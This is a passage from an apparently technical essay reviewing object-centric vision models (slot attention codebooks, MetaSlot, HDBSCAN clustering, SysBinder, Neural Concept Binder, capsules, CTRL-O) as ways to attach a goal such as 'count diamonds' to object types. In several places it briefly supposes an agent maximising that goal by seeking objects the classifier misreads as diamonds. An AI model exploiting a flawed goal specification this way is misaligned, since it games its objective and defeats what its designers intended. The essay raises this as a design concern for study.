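Here $\bar a_k$ is the map's average, so patches where the slot has more than its average share get a multiplier above one. Slot attention then runs again with the same starting slots and weights, but each slot now receives patch features scaled by both lists. If the first pass has roughly found a dog, the second can give more weight to features that matter for dogs and to the area where the dog seems to be.

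Attaching a goal to a code is complicated because the code belongs to the slot from the first pass. In some of Kim and colleagues' examples, the first pass failed to separate the objects and the second divided the picture differently. The final slot may then cover something different from the slot that received the code. A designer could look up the final slot in the codebook instead, but the codebook learned its cells from first-pass slots.

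Training on COCO used no labels, yet many of the codes seem to match categories a person would name. Code 124 shows pizza, code 359 shows dogs, and others show zebras, clocks, motorcycles and skiers. Objects with the same code vary in appearance and position. These codes are probably the closest thing in slot research to Arbital's learned Category #803,844.

Not every code corresponds to a single kind of object. Code 468 covers several species of animal, and code 328 covers various parts of people. Code 236 is sky and code 508 is crowds. Code 223 is mostly assigned to the top left corner of the picture, apparently because the decoder has to reconstruct that corner first, without any surrounding content to use. Kim and colleagues count only one or two such positional codes among the 512.

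According to the paper, most codes consistently represent a single category, but its main text supports this only with pictures. The natural measure would be purity, the share of a code's slots that show its most common kind of object. The share of all dogs that get code 359 would also matter, because a dog could just as easily get the code for mixed animals. The main experiments measure only how well the masks fit and report neither figure. Both would be fairly easy to calculate, because COCO labels its objects.

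The mask scores are a poor substitute. The full method raises foreground ARI on COCO from DINOSAUR's published 34.1 to 37.4. In a shorter training run, it scored 37.3 and a version that used the raw slots instead of their codes scored 36.3, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the codes.

### MetaSlot and the second diamond

A model can also use codes to detect duplicate slots. If two slots describe the same truck, both should be nearest to the same codebook entry, and the model could drop one of them. *MetaSlot* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea, with a codebook of 512 entries called prototypes.

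MetaSlot first runs ordinary slot attention and finds the nearest prototype for each slot. When several slots have the same prototype, it keeps the first in the list and masks the others:

$$\text{keep}_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if no earlier slot has the prototype } k(s_i)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Each remaining slot then restarts from its prototype, and slot attention runs a second time without the masked slots. During this pass, MetaSlot adds noise to the image features and reduces the noise to zero round by round, which made training more stable. The final slots go to the decoder and update the prototypes. MetaSlot resets any prototype that has gone unused for too long.

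Suppose the scene contains two diamonds, each with its own slot after the first pass, and the codebook assigns both slots to the diamond prototype, as the goal requires. The rule treats the second slot as a duplicate and masks it. The first slot restarts from the prototype, so it loses whatever distinguished its diamond from the other one. The decoder still has to reconstruct both diamonds, so one slot will probably cover both, though the table's slot might cover the second diamond instead.

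A goal that counts diamonds would then count one. Summing mass could still give the right total if the slot covers both diamonds, but a diamond that shares a slot with the table would probably add nothing to the total. Category slots have the same limitation. MetaSlot's mask allows at most one slot per prototype in each scene, although MetaSlot doesn't reserve slots for categories in advance.

The two diamonds would keep separate slots if they had different prototypes, which could happen by accident. Liu and colleagues list it as a limitation that MetaSlot's prototypes can pick up an object's position in the picture as well as its kind, so two diamonds on opposite sides might get different prototypes. They suggest making the prototypes independent of position. That would give the goal a cleaner diamond type, but with this rule it would also make the model worse at keeping individuals of the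 same kind apart, so the mask would be more likely to remove a real diamond.

None of their experiments isolates scenes with two objects of the same kind, and their list of limitations does not mention the problem. The closest evidence is a comparison on COCO with and without the mask. The mask raises foreground ARI from 38.2 to 40.3 and mean best overlap for objects from 28.5 to 29.5, so on average, removing duplicates seems to help more than any merging of separate objects hurts. These averages cover all the pictures, though, and the mask could still worsen results on those with several objects of one kind.

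The results on ClevrTex, where each scene has about ten textured solids, are mixed. MetaSlot raised foreground ARI from 87.4 to 92.4 with one decoder, left it almost unchanged with another, and lowered it from 82.7 to 77.6 with a third. If the mask regularly merged separate objects, the score would probably fall with all three. However, two cubes with different textures may well have different prototypes, so these scenes aren't quite like the case of two diamonds.

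MetaSlot's largest reported gain, on a set of YouTube videos, is also the hardest to interpret. Foreground ARI rose from 49.0 to 67.3, but mean best overlap rose only from 30.8 to 33.7. Chatzisavvas and colleagues point out that foreground ARI favours divisions that are too coarse. A mask that merged similar objects would produce such divisions, but the gain could also come from fragmenting fewer objects. Separately scoring the pictures that contain several objects of the same kind would help to distinguish these explanations.

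A designer could avoid most of the problem by masking a slot only if it shares both a prototype and a region of the picture with another slot. Two slots on one diamond would still count as duplicates if their attention maps overlapped, but slots on two diamonds at opposite ends of a table would not.

The evidence for what the prototypes mean is again mainly pictures. On COCO, Liu and colleagues show prototype 268 with keyboards, 240 with umbrellas, 208 with trucks and 445 with people. On VOC, they show six random slots from each of the 20 prototypes with the most slots. Choosing the slots at random is a good precaution, but the prototypes with the most slots are likely to be the best ones. About half of the 512 prototypes corresponded to objects too rare for the model to learn a clear prototype. Liu and colleagues also trained a small classifier to name the object in each slot on COCO, and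 it was 36% accurate, against 33% for DINOSAUR. This result measures how much information the slots contain about kinds of object, but it doesn't show whether the prototypes sort the slots by kind.

### Choosing codes for a goal

A code number gives a designer something definite to write into a goal. It applies to slots from any scene, whatever their order, and comes from a list short enough for a person to inspect. But the number has no name, so somebody has to find the code for diamond. They could look at pictures, but it is more reliable to run the model on a few hundred labelled objects and record which codes they get. This would also produce the missing purity figures. Suppose a designer does this with 100 diamonds and 100 pieces of glass.

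| Code | Diamonds | Pieces of glass |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 70 | 5 |
| 203 | 5 | 0 |
| 40 | 25 | 60 |
| All others | 0 | 35 |

Diamonds have three codes in this example. Training doesn't guarantee one code per kind of object, and with a large codebook several per kind seem likely. COCO distinguishes 91 kinds of object, so 512 codes would be more than five for each if none were used for sky or crowds. This is easy to deal with, because the goal can refer to a set of codes. A goal that refers to both code 17 and code 203 would count 75 of the diamonds and 5 pieces of glass.

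Code 40 is more difficult because it contains both the other 25 diamonds and 60 pieces of glass. Including it rewards the agent for making that kind of glass, and leaving it out means the agent gets nothing for a quarter of the diamonds it makes. No choice of codes can separate objects that share a code. Even the five pieces of glass under code 17 are a problem, because an agent that maximises $U$ would look for what distinguishes them from other glass and make more like them.

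Using a larger codebook to make the cells smaller can worsen segmentation. When Kim and colleagues doubled theirs from 512 codes to 1,024, foreground ARI on COCO fell from 37.3 to 31.4. They suggest that the additional codes capture differences in appearance or position instead of kind. Another approach is to give each attribute its own codebook, so that colour and position no longer share codes with kind. Kori and colleagues propose this as future work, and SysBinder, a model whose slots consist of separate blocks, already does something similar.

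## Clustering slot contents after training

The codebooks in the previous section learn their codes during training. A designer could instead train an ordinary slot model without types and look for types afterwards. To do this, the designer runs the trained model on many scenes, pools all the slot vectors, and uses a clustering algorithm to group similar ones. Each cluster then serves as a slot type.

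Slot attention already clusters the patches of a single picture. In *Understanding Clustering in Slot Attention via Particle Dynamics*, Joy, Rasal and colleagues (2026) removed all its learned components. The resulting method was closely related to soft k-means and performed about as well as slot attention on the VOC photographs, so grouping patches into objects seems to need little learning. Because this grouping stays within a single picture, a designer who wants to find types has to cluster the slots themselves.

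### K-means and HDBSCAN

The simplest algorithm is k-means. The user chooses the number of clusters, and the algorithm starts with that many centres. It assigns every slot to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its slots, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing.

Choosing the number of clusters in advance can put different types of object in the same cluster. Suppose each slot has a single component, with values of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for three pieces of glass, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 for three diamonds, and 20 for a robot's arm. With two clusters, the best k-means solution gives the arm its own cluster and groups the diamonds with the glass.

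HDBSCAN, a density-based method, looks for crowded regions separated by sparse ones. It first defines a distance that is large for isolated points:

$$d(a,b)=\max\big\{\kappa(a),\ \kappa(b),\ \lVert a-b\rVert\big\}$$

Here $\kappa(a)$ is the distance from $a$ to a near neighbour, such as its fifth nearest. The algorithm then links all points closer than some threshold and gradually lowers the threshold, which breaks the collection into pieces. It ignores pieces below a minimum size and keeps those that survive over a long range of thresholds. In the example, with a minimum size of three, the glass and the diamonds form two clusters and the arm belongs to neither. The user has to choose the minimum size but not the number of clusters.

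Kirilenko, Vorobyov and colleagues (2023), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Mixture Module*, clustered whole slots from many pictures. They discarded empty slots, which their variant of slot attention can detect, then fitted a Gaussian mixture, a relative of k-means that gives each cluster a spread as well as a centre. To test the clusters, they replaced slots with new ones drawn from the same cluster and decoded the result. On cartoon faces, the new pictures had a Fréchet inception distance (a measure of realism, where lower is better) of 32.1, against 27.0 with the original slots. In one example, the replacement slot gave the face a similar but slightly different hairstyle. The test mainly measures image quality, so a cluster based on position, such as "things in the lower left", could pass it.

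### What whole slots have in common

*LINSLOT* (Gandhi, Giri and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence about how attributes such as colour and position combine in a slot. It uses sets of four pictures. The first two differ in one attribute of one object, such as a change from red to blue, and the other two show the same change to a different object. Subtracting the slots within each pair gives two estimates of the direction from red to blue. For slot attention on simple CLEVR scenes, the two estimates had a cosine similarity of 0.66, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The similarity was 0.22 for changes to different attributes.

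A slot therefore looks roughly like a sum, with one term $f_j(c_j)$ for the value $c_j$ of each attribute. If the terms for different attributes are close to perpendicular, the squared distance between two slots is about

$$\lVert s-s'\rVert^2\approx\sum_j\big\lVert f_j(c_j)-f_j(c'_j)\big\rVert^2$$

Clustering whole slots uses only the total distance between them. To take invented numbers, if a change of position moves a slot by 6 units, a change of colour by 3 and a change of material by 1, the slots will cluster by position first and colour second, and material will hardly matter. Gandhi and colleagues measured how many independent directions each attribute takes up. On a version of CLEVR with 137 colours, they found about eight for position, seven for colour and three for material. These counts don't measure how far the slots move, so they are only weak evidence that material has little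 effect on the clusters.

*Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* comes closest to a direct test on photographs. After training DINOSAUR, it runs k-means on one vector per slot from all the pictures, then matches the clusters to human categories so that their areas overlap as much as possible. Each vector is the average of the pretrained image features under the slot's mask. The slots themselves were also considered, but presumably they made worse clusters. The result also depends on the number of clusters. DINOSAUR's slots cover background as well as objects, so with only as many clusters as there are kinds of object, k-means merges some of the kinds.

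Clusters can also split a human-defined category. *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation with Self-supervised Object-centric Representations* (2022), which clusters features of whole objects instead of slots, found one cluster for sitting people and another for standing people. Its stricter scoring method allows only one cluster per category, so one of the two scored zero. That is too harsh for our purposes, because a goal can list several clusters, just as it can list several codes.

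*Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning with Semantic Grouping* (2022) shows how far such groups are from human categories. Its model learns 27 prototypes during training, shared by all pictures. When these were matched one-to-one with the 27 categories of COCO-Stuff, a labelled set of photographs, the average overlap per category was 18.3 out of 100, and 42.4% of pixels had the right category. An earlier method got 56.5% of pixels right but had an average overlap of only 14.3, probably because it did well on a few categories that fill a lot of the picture, such as sky. Diamonds would fill very little of a picture. Better image features may well have improved on these results since.

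Labels would help with this, because a classifier trained on them can ignore position and colour. Chatzisavvas and colleagues, for example, used labels for the 20 VOC categories to train a small classifier that names the object in each slot. K-means uses no labels, so it has no information about which differences to ignore.

### Dividing a slot into blocks

One remedy is to separate the attributes first and cluster each on its own. Singh, Kim and Ahn (2022), in *Neural Systematic Binder*, describe an ordinary slot as "an entangled vector" and replace it with a row of $M$ blocks, each meant for one attribute. Their method, SysBinder, begins each round as slot attention does, by giving slot $n$ a weighted average $u_n$ of the patches it has won. SysBinder then cuts $u_n$ into $M$ equal segments and updates each block from its own segment, with its own small network:

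$$s_{n,m}\leftarrow \mathrm{GRU}_m(s_{n,m},\,u_{n,m})$$

After a further small network for each block, the block has to pass through a bottleneck. Every block position $m$ has a memory $C_m$ of learned prototypes, and SysBinder replaces the block with a mixture of them:

$$s_{n,m}\leftarrow \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{s_{n,m}\,C_m^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)C_m$$

where $d$ is the length of a block. The model trains only on reconstructing pictures, and nobody tells it that block 3 should be colour. The bottleneck makes that kind of division economical, though. With eight colours and three shapes, a block that held both would need something like 24 prototypes, while two separate blocks could manage with 8 and 3.

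Unlike slots, which are exchangeable, the blocks within a slot have a meaningful order. Block 3 of every slot goes through the same network and the same memory, so if it holds colour in one slot, it should hold colour in all of them.

A kind of object then becomes a conjunction of attribute values. Let $k_m(s)$ be the cluster number of block $m$, $R$ the set of blocks that matter, and $A_m$ the clusters that the designer accepts for block $m$. The type classifier is

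$$c(s)=\prod_{m\in R}\mathbf{1}\big[k_m(s)\in A_m\big]$$

For "purple cube", $R$ contains the colour and shape blocks. Position is simply left out, so a purple cube counts wherever it is.

### The Neural Concept Binder

SysBinder's blocks are continuous mixtures and have no cluster numbers. Stammer, Wüst and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Concept Binder*, assign these numbers after training. They run a trained SysBinder on unlabelled pictures that each contain one object, and keep the slot with the highest attention value. On 2,000 such pictures, this rule agreed with the true outlines 99.45% of the time. They then run HDBSCAN separately for each block position, once on all the first blocks, once on all the second blocks, and so on.

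From each cluster, the Neural Concept Binder stores the average block and some typical examples. To describe a new object, it compares each of the object's blocks with the stored ones for that position and takes the cluster number of the nearest. If $e^m_l$ is stored block $l$ for position $m$ and $v_l$ is its cluster number, then

$$k_m(s)=v_{l^*},\qquad l^*=\arg\min_l\lVert e^m_l-s_m\rVert$$

On CLEVR, this turns 2,048 continuous numbers into a list of at most sixteen cluster numbers. HDBSCAN can leave an unusual block unassigned, but the lookup loses this advantage because it always returns the nearest cluster, however far away, much as a codebook does.

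Stammer and colleagues tested how much information each object's encoding retains by training decision trees to predict the object's shape, colour, material and size from it. The table shows average accuracy on CLEVR, in percent.

| Encoding | 2,000 labelled objects | 20 labelled objects |
|---|---|---|
| SysBinder, continuous | 98.9 | 79.1 |
| Neural Concept Binder | 97.3 | 88.6 |
| Neural Concept Binder with k-means | 97.3 | 73.5 |
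| SysBinder, made discrete after training | 86.2 | 49.8 |
| SysBinder, made discrete gradually during training | 88.9 | 58.6 |
| Neural Language of Thought Model | 54.1 | 41.5 |
| SysBinder, discrete from the start | 36.5 | 36.5 |

With plenty of labels, clustering lowers the score by less than two points. With only 20 labels, the clusters do better than the continuous blocks they came from. A designer with a handful of labelled diamonds would be in this second situation. K-means does as well as HDBSCAN with 2,000 labels but far worse with 20, perhaps because a decision tree can compensate for badly drawn clusters if it has enough examples of each.

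The models that had to learn discrete codes directly did poorly. (The Neural Language of Thought Model is related to SysBinder and uses codebooks.) The last row equals chance accuracy, since CLEVR has three shapes, eight colours, two materials and two sizes, and the average of 1/3, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/2 is 36.5%. It seems easier to let a model learn continuous blocks first and cluster them afterwards.

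Only the material score matters for the diamond goal, and an average over four attributes can hide a low one. If the other three scores are perfect, the material score could be as low as 89% with an average of 97.3%, and as low as 54% with an average of 88.6%. Random guessing would score 50%.

### One grey, several clusters

The clusters don't exactly match human words. HDBSCAN can divide a single attribute value, such as grey, into several clusters. In one colour block, two clusters contained purple objects and a third was ambiguous. On CLEVR, most blocks had 50 or fewer clusters, but a few had many more. Some of those blocks held no useful information, and others encoded position, which varies continuously and has no natural gaps for HDBSCAN to find.

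An experiment with classification rules shows how an attribute can disappear from a type. Stammer and colleagues trained a neural network to sort objects into three classes using their cluster numbers, then checked which clusters its decisions depended on. For the class "large grey cube", they depended on one cluster for large size and four containing grey, one of which also contained red. A person reading these clusters would conclude that the class was "a large grey object". Similarly, the clusters for "small metal cube" indicated "a small cube", and those for "large blue sphere" indicated "a blue sphere".

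The blocks may still contain information about material. The three classes were large grey cubes, small metal cubes and large blue spheres, so the network could pick out the second class by size alone. Similarly, if the only small clear objects in a diamond classifier's training scenes were diamonds, it could learn "small and clear" and would later classify glass beads as diamonds.

Explicit clusters make such a shortcut easier to remove. In a related test, all the large cubes in the training pictures were grey. The classifier was right 99.2% of the time on similar pictures but only 79.3% when the cubes could be any colour. Setting the grey clusters to zero and retraining the classifier reduced the problem more than a more demanding method that penalised the network for relying on grey.

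### Sudoku with pictures

A goal depends on every object in the scene, so a harder test is whether a model can identify every object in a set correctly. Stammer and colleagues built Sudoku puzzles in which pictures replace the digits. For example, every 1 might be a picture of a yellow sphere. A decision tree learns which pictures stand for each digit from up to ten examples per digit, then classifies the pictures in the 51 filled cells. An ordinary Sudoku program then fills in the empty cells, but one misclassified picture can make the puzzle unsolvable.

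With ten examples per digit, the Neural Concept Binder's clusters led to a solution in about 50% of puzzles, averaged over two versions of the puzzle. A slot attention encoder trained on labelled attributes led to a solution in about 61%, and SysBinder's discrete codes in none. The unlabelled clusters did better than the labelled encoder when only shape and colour mattered (63% against 44%), but worse when size and material mattered too (38% against 78%). The second version is the relevant one for a goal about material.

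The clusters misread about 4.5% of the pictures in that version. If the errors were independent, all 51 cells would be right in only about 10% of puzzles, so the errors must have been concentrated in some puzzles and some trained models. The three models differed a lot, with a standard deviation of 27 points. A diamond goal is less sensitive to these errors because each misread stone changes the total by only one, at least until an agent starts looking for stones that the model misreads.

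### Editing the clusters

A designer can change the list of stored blocks without retraining the network. They can merge two clusters, such as the two purples, by giving them the same number, delete a cluster by removing its stored blocks, or add one by storing blocks from chosen examples under a new number. In one test, Stammer and colleagues replaced the contents of an unhelpful position block with examples of "left" and "right", and a classifier could then easily tell the two apart.

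They also tried revision on the Sudoku models, with GPT-4 (OpenAI's vision-language model) and a simulated human as revisers. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Clusters | Shape and colour, 1 example | Shape and colour, 10 examples | All four attributes, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrevised | 6.1 | 63.2 | 38.2 |
| Revised by GPT-4 | 34.6 | 61.8 | 27.8 |
| Revised by simulated human | 54.4 | 70.1 | 49.0 |

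A decision tree trained to predict the objects' attributes stood in for the human. Clusters unimportant to the tree's predictions were deleted, and none were merged. This is evidence that good feedback would help, but not that a person looking at pictures would give such feedback. Excluding models whose blocks were poor to begin with raised the last figure from 49.0% to 72.7%, so the quality of the blocks matters at least as much as the editing.

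GPT-4 looked at pictures and listed the properties of the examples in each cluster. The procedure then deleted clusters whose examples had nothing in common and merged clusters that shared a property. GPT-4's descriptions were inconsistent, so the procedure removed too much on the harder puzzles. A current model would probably describe coloured solids more reliably, but the merging rule would still be dangerous for diamonds, because it would merge a diamond cluster with a glass cluster if the examples in both were all described as "clear".

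### Blocks from finished slots

SysBinder has to learn its blocks and its slots together, which rules out using it on an existing slot model. The method of Gandhi and colleagues, LinSlot, infers blocks from slots that slot attention has already produced. It projects a slot $s$ onto a set of learned directions $u_k$, which gives the pieces $(s\cdot u_k)\,u_k$. The blocks then compete for these pieces, much as slots compete for patches, and each block passes through a memory of prototypes as in SysBinder. Training also requires that the blocks add up to the slot again:

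$$\hat s=\sum_{j=1}^{M}f_j(c_j)+b,\qquad \mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}+\lambda\sum_i\lVert s_i-\hat s_i\rVert$$

Here $c_j$ is block $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second requirement. The slot model trains first alone and then with the blocks, so its slots can still change during the joint training.

Two scores describe how well attributes and blocks correspond. Disentanglement is 1 if each block matters for only one attribute, and completeness is 1 if each attribute depends on only one block. LinSlot beats SysBinder on both in simple scenes and roughly equals the best method in textured ones. In one set of experiments, the full model scored 0.97 for disentanglement but 0.73 for completeness. Each block therefore mostly encodes one attribute, but an attribute can be spread over several blocks, so a designer who found one material block would have to look for others.

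Gandhi and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the data determine the blocks up to their order and a constant shift. One condition is that a slot's blocks have no more components in total than the slot itself. In the settings they list, a slot has 192 components and so does each of its eight or sixteen blocks, so the theorem doesn't cover the models they trained. All their tests of block discovery use computer-rendered solids, and none compares clusters of blocks with human categories.

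### A material attribute for diamond

Diamond is a material and can have any shape, size or position, so in principle the conjunction needs only one condition. The difficulty is finding a block, or a few blocks, in which diamond and glass fall into different clusters. CLEVR has only two materials, which look very different, and the "materials" in the textured scenes are surface patterns. Distinguishing materials in either dataset is not much like telling diamond from glass.

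Training a model to reconstruct images rewards it for storing whatever changes the picture. A cut diamond bends and scatters light more strongly than glass, but in a small image this may alter only a few pixels, and a model could leave it out with almost no increase in reconstruction error. If the slots for diamond and glass are then the same, dividing them into blocks or clustering them differently won't distinguish the two materials.

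The four-picture test is a fairly easy check to run before clustering. A designer could photograph pairs of stones, one diamond and one glass, matched in cut, size and position, and subtract one stone's slot from the other's in each pair. If the differences point in a consistent direction $w$, the score $s\cdot w$, with a suitable cut-off, is already a rough type classifier. The method works less well in realistic scenes. On MOVi-C, where objects are rendered on natural backgrounds, the similarity between two estimates of the same change was only 0.22, against 0.10 for changes to different attributes. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to slots that split or merged objects.

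## Slots conditioned on a type or a name

With a codebook or a clustering algorithm, a designer has to find out afterwards which code or cluster corresponds to diamonds. The designer can instead choose the type first and assign it a unit or slot before the network processes the scene. They then know which unit or slot is meant for diamonds, but it may not hold one.

### Capsules

Capsule networks are the clearest case. A capsule is a group of neurons whose joint activity forms a vector, and each capsule stands for one type of thing. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, trained such a network on handwritten digits, with ten capsules in the last layer, one per digit. The direction of a capsule's vector describes how the digit looks, for example its slant or width. The length of the vector gives the probability that the digit is there at all. To keep lengths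 below one, the network rescales each capsule's total input $h$:

$$v=\frac{\lVert h\rVert^2}{1+\lVert h\rVert^2}\cdot\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

An input of length 3 gives an output of length 0.9, and an input of length 1/3 gives 0.1. These two output lengths are also the targets in training:

$$L_k=T_k\max(0,\,0.9-\lVert v_k\rVert)^2+0.5\,(1-T_k)\max(0,\,\lVert v_k\rVert-0.1)^2$$

where $T_k$ is 1 if digit $k$ is in the picture and 0 if it isn't. The second term matters for goals, because it trains the capsule of an absent digit to stay short. A diamond capsule would learn from every diamond-free picture to report no diamond.

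Each capsule in the layer below predicts the output of each digit capsule, and over several rounds it sends more of its own output to the digit capsules whose outputs agree with its predictions. This helps the network separate overlapping objects. On pictures of two digits whose bounding boxes overlapped by 80% on average, the network had an error rate of 5.2%, compared with 8.1% for an ordinary convolutional network.

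Sabour and colleagues used only pictures of two different digits, and they call this restriction a weakness of capsules. A diamond capsule would have the same weakness as any category slot, since its length can't exceed one however many diamonds there are.

The lower layers of the same network repeat each kind of capsule at every point of a 6 by 6 grid, which suggests a partial fix. With a diamond capsule at each point, a network could represent 36 diamonds. This assumes that each location contains at most one object, which *Learning with Capsules*, a survey by De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte and colleagues (2022), lists among the foundations of the field. Two small diamonds at one grid point would still count as one, and a large diamond that covered four points might count as four.

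Locatello and colleagues suspected that reserved units could harm generalisation, and the weights show why. Each pair of lower and higher capsules has its own weight matrix, so what the network learns about the edges of a ruby does not help the diamond capsule, and an object of an eleventh type has no capsule. Shared slots avoid both problems, but they do not identify an object's type, and they lack the signal that trained a capsule to indicate when nothing was there.

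### Learned queries and boxes

A compromise is to keep slot attention and change only the slots' starting vectors. BO-QSA, a 2023 variant, replaces the randomly drawn vectors with learned queries, one per slot, which stay the same from scene to scene. It uses no labels, but a query can still specialise. If the slot that starts from query 4 often ends up representing the sky, training can adjust query 4 to suit sky.

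Reconstruction gives the queries no particular reason to specialise in kinds of object, though, and the regularities other researchers found in slots with fixed starting values concerned backgrounds and places. Separately learned starting values made object discovery worse for Locatello and colleagues, but helped slightly when the network trained on labelled properties. This is weak evidence about BO-QSA, which trains its queries differently, but it fits the idea that specialised starting values help mainly when labels define the specialities. Three diamonds would also still need three slots, so three queries would have to specialise in diamonds, and the goal would have to list them all.

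SAVi, a slot model for video, starts its slots from boxes that a person or another program draws around the objects in the first frame. The boxes specify which object each slot should follow, but not what kind of object it is. If someone draws boxes around three diamonds, three slots should stay on those diamonds, but the boxes don't help the model recognize a fourth that appears in a later frame. An automatic detector could draw the boxes instead, but then the detector would be classifying the objects by type and the slots would only be tracking them.

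### CTRL-O

In *CTRL-O* (2025), Didolkar, Zadaianchuk and colleagues initialize slots from phrases. A language model (LLaMA-3-8B) turns a phrase such as "a black purse" into a vector $\ell$. A frozen vision network, DINOv2, turns the picture into patch features, and a small trainable transformer adjusts them. Given $M$ phrases, the first $M$ slots start from the phrases. The other slots start from random draws and can take the rest of the scene. Slot attention then runs as usual. The decoder receives each slot together with its phrase and is trained to reconstruct the DINOv2 features.

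Starting a slot from a name turns out to do very little by itself. Reconstruction is just as good if the slot that started from "dog" describes the sofa and a free slot describes the dog. CTRL-O therefore adds a contrastive loss. It adds up the patch features $h_k$, weighted by slot $i$'s attention $a_{ik}$, passes the result through a small network $f$, and compares it with the phrases:

$$z_i=f\Big(\sum_k a_{ik}h_k\Big),\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot\ell_i/\tau)}{\sum_t\exp(z_i\cdot\ell_t/\tau)}$$

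The sum over $t$ covers the phrases for all the pictures in the training batch, and $\tau$ is 0.1. The loss is low if the patches the "dog" slot takes match "dog" better than they match the other phrases, so the slot has to attend to the dog.

The main measure is Binding Hits, the percentage of queried slots whose mask is the best match for the requested object. These are the results on COCO:

| What the model trains with | Binding Hits | Foreground ARI | Mean best overlap |
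|---|---|---|---|
| Query as starting value only | 8.1 | 34.5 | 22.4 |
| Query also in the decoder | 10.1 | 43.8 | 25.8 |
| Contrastive loss, no query in the decoder | 56.3 | 44.8 | 27.3 |
| Contrastive loss and query in the decoder | 61.3 | 47.5 | 27.2 |
| Query as starting value, plus the true masks | 71.2 | 69.8 | 35.4 |

So the full method misses almost four objects in ten, and even a model that trains on the true outlines misses nearly three.

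The 61.3% figure overstates how well the model would support a goal about a type, because the model was given each object's location as well as its category. COCO pictures often contain several objects of one category, which makes a category name alone ambiguous, so Didolkar and colleagues combined each name with the coordinates of the object's centre. A designer would have to find the object before supplying those coordinates.

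CTRL-O also tests a version trained on language alone, using the region descriptions in Visual Genome (a collection of annotated photographs). On seven sets of phrases that each refer to one object, its masks overlapped the true ones by between 20% and 25%. Compared with Shatter & Gather, which finds its slots first and then attaches the phrase to the best one, this version did better on two sets, equally well on one and worse on four. When the training data also included object centres, CTRL-O did better on six. A name alone seems to work about as well after segmentation as before it, and much of CTRL-O's advantage comes from information about where objects are.

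Supplying a name in advance does give control over how large a piece the slot covers. For a photograph of a skier, "The brown pants worn by the skier" produced a slot for the legs, and "Man going down ski slope" produced one for the whole person. A query for the diamond in a gold ring could similarly keep the gold out of the slot, which would remove one of the worst errors in a goal that sums mass.

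### Neural Slot Interpreters

*Neural Slot Interpreters* (Dedhia and Jha, 2024) instead uses labels to shape its slots during training. The slots start from noise, as in DINOSAUR, and take only the picture as input.

Each training picture comes with a list of descriptions, one per object. On COCO a description is a category and a bounding box, such as "vase" and four coordinates. On computer-rendered scenes it can include colour, shape, material and size. One network turns each description into a vector $d_n$, taking the rest of the list into account, and another maps each slot to a vector $p_k$ in the same space. The match between a picture and a list is

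$$S=\sum_{n}\max_k\; p_k\cdot d_n$$

Each description goes to the slot that fits it best, and $S$ is the sum of those scores. If "diamond" scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 with three slots, and "table" scores 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, then $S$ is 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6. Without labels for which slot goes with which description, the model learns to pick the right list of descriptions for each picture in a batch of 128, and the right picture for each list. It also learns to reconstruct the image features.

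| Model, on COCO | Foreground ARI | Overlap with objects | Overlap with classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 40.1 | 27.2 | 26.5 |
| One labelled object per slot | 32.2 | 18.3 | 19.6 |
| Neural Slot Interpreter | 44.2 | 28.1 | 32.1 |

The model in the middle row uses Hungarian matching to pair each slot with a single labelled object, and Dedhia and Jha attribute its low scores to that restriction. Some of the differences may come from the number of slots, since a model with fewer slots will tend to put more into each. An appendix lists 15 slots for the Neural Slot Interpreter on COCO, but 93 in training and 30 in testing for the other two models.

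The method matched descriptions to pictures nearly as well with 10,000 annotated COCO pictures as with the full training set of about 100,000, and as few as 100 improved segmentation. On simple rendered solids, a classifier using slots trained with 100 annotated scenes came within 3% of one using slots trained with the full set. A few hundred careful descriptions of gems might therefore help a lot, provided that the gems look as different from each other as coloured cubes do.

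When Dedhia and Jha removed the categories from the COCO descriptions, the results barely worsened, but removing the bounding boxes worsened them more. The slots seem to have learned more from the labels about where objects are than about what they are, which is less encouraging for attaching a goal to a type.

### A query for something absent

An agent that seeks diamonds will often be in scenes without any. In those scenes, the query "diamond" should ideally return an empty slot.

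Locatello and colleagues found that when ordinary slot attention has more slots than objects, the spare slots take only background, but those slots had no query. CTRL-O trains its queried slots only on objects that the annotators marked in the picture, and Binding Hits is defined only for objects that are present, so neither its training nor its main test covers queries for absent objects.

In slot attention, the diamond slot's vector could look like a clear description of glass even if the slot wins very little of the glass. The update is a weighted average, which depends only on the relative sizes of the weights. If the slot wins 1% of one patch of glass and 3% of another, the update is the same as if it had won 20% and 60%. The slot's mask should still be faint when its shares are small, so a designer would do better to check the mask than the vector.

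One piece of indirect evidence suggests that a slot that misses its object can hold something else. When Didolkar and colleagues fed CTRL-O's slots to an image generator, some requests for a picture centred on a cell phone produced one that emphasised a person in the background. *CTRL-O* attributes this at least partly to slots that bound to the wrong region.

The contrastive score doesn't settle the matter, because it only compares phrases with each other. Suppose the features of a piece of glass have a similarity of 0.6 to "diamond" and 0.3 to "table". With $\tau=0.1$, "diamond" gets

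$$\frac{e^{6}}{e^{6}+e^{3}}\approx 95\%$$

If the list also contains "glass", with a similarity of 0.7, the share of "diamond" falls to about 27%, even though the object has not changed. A goal that used this score would therefore depend on what else was on the list.

The Neural Slot Interpreter has a similar gap, since the maximum in its formula always returns some slot. Dedhia and Jha searched a database of slots by description and reliably got the right objects "if they exist in the database". A search for a missing object would return the nearest slot.

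None of this looks hard to fix. The capsule loss already trains a unit to indicate absence. In Locatello and colleagues' experiment with labelled properties, each slot predicted a score between 0 and 1 for whether it held an object. CTRL-O could learn the same kind of score from queries for objects that aren't in the picture, preferably ones that resemble the objects that are.

### Several diamonds and one query

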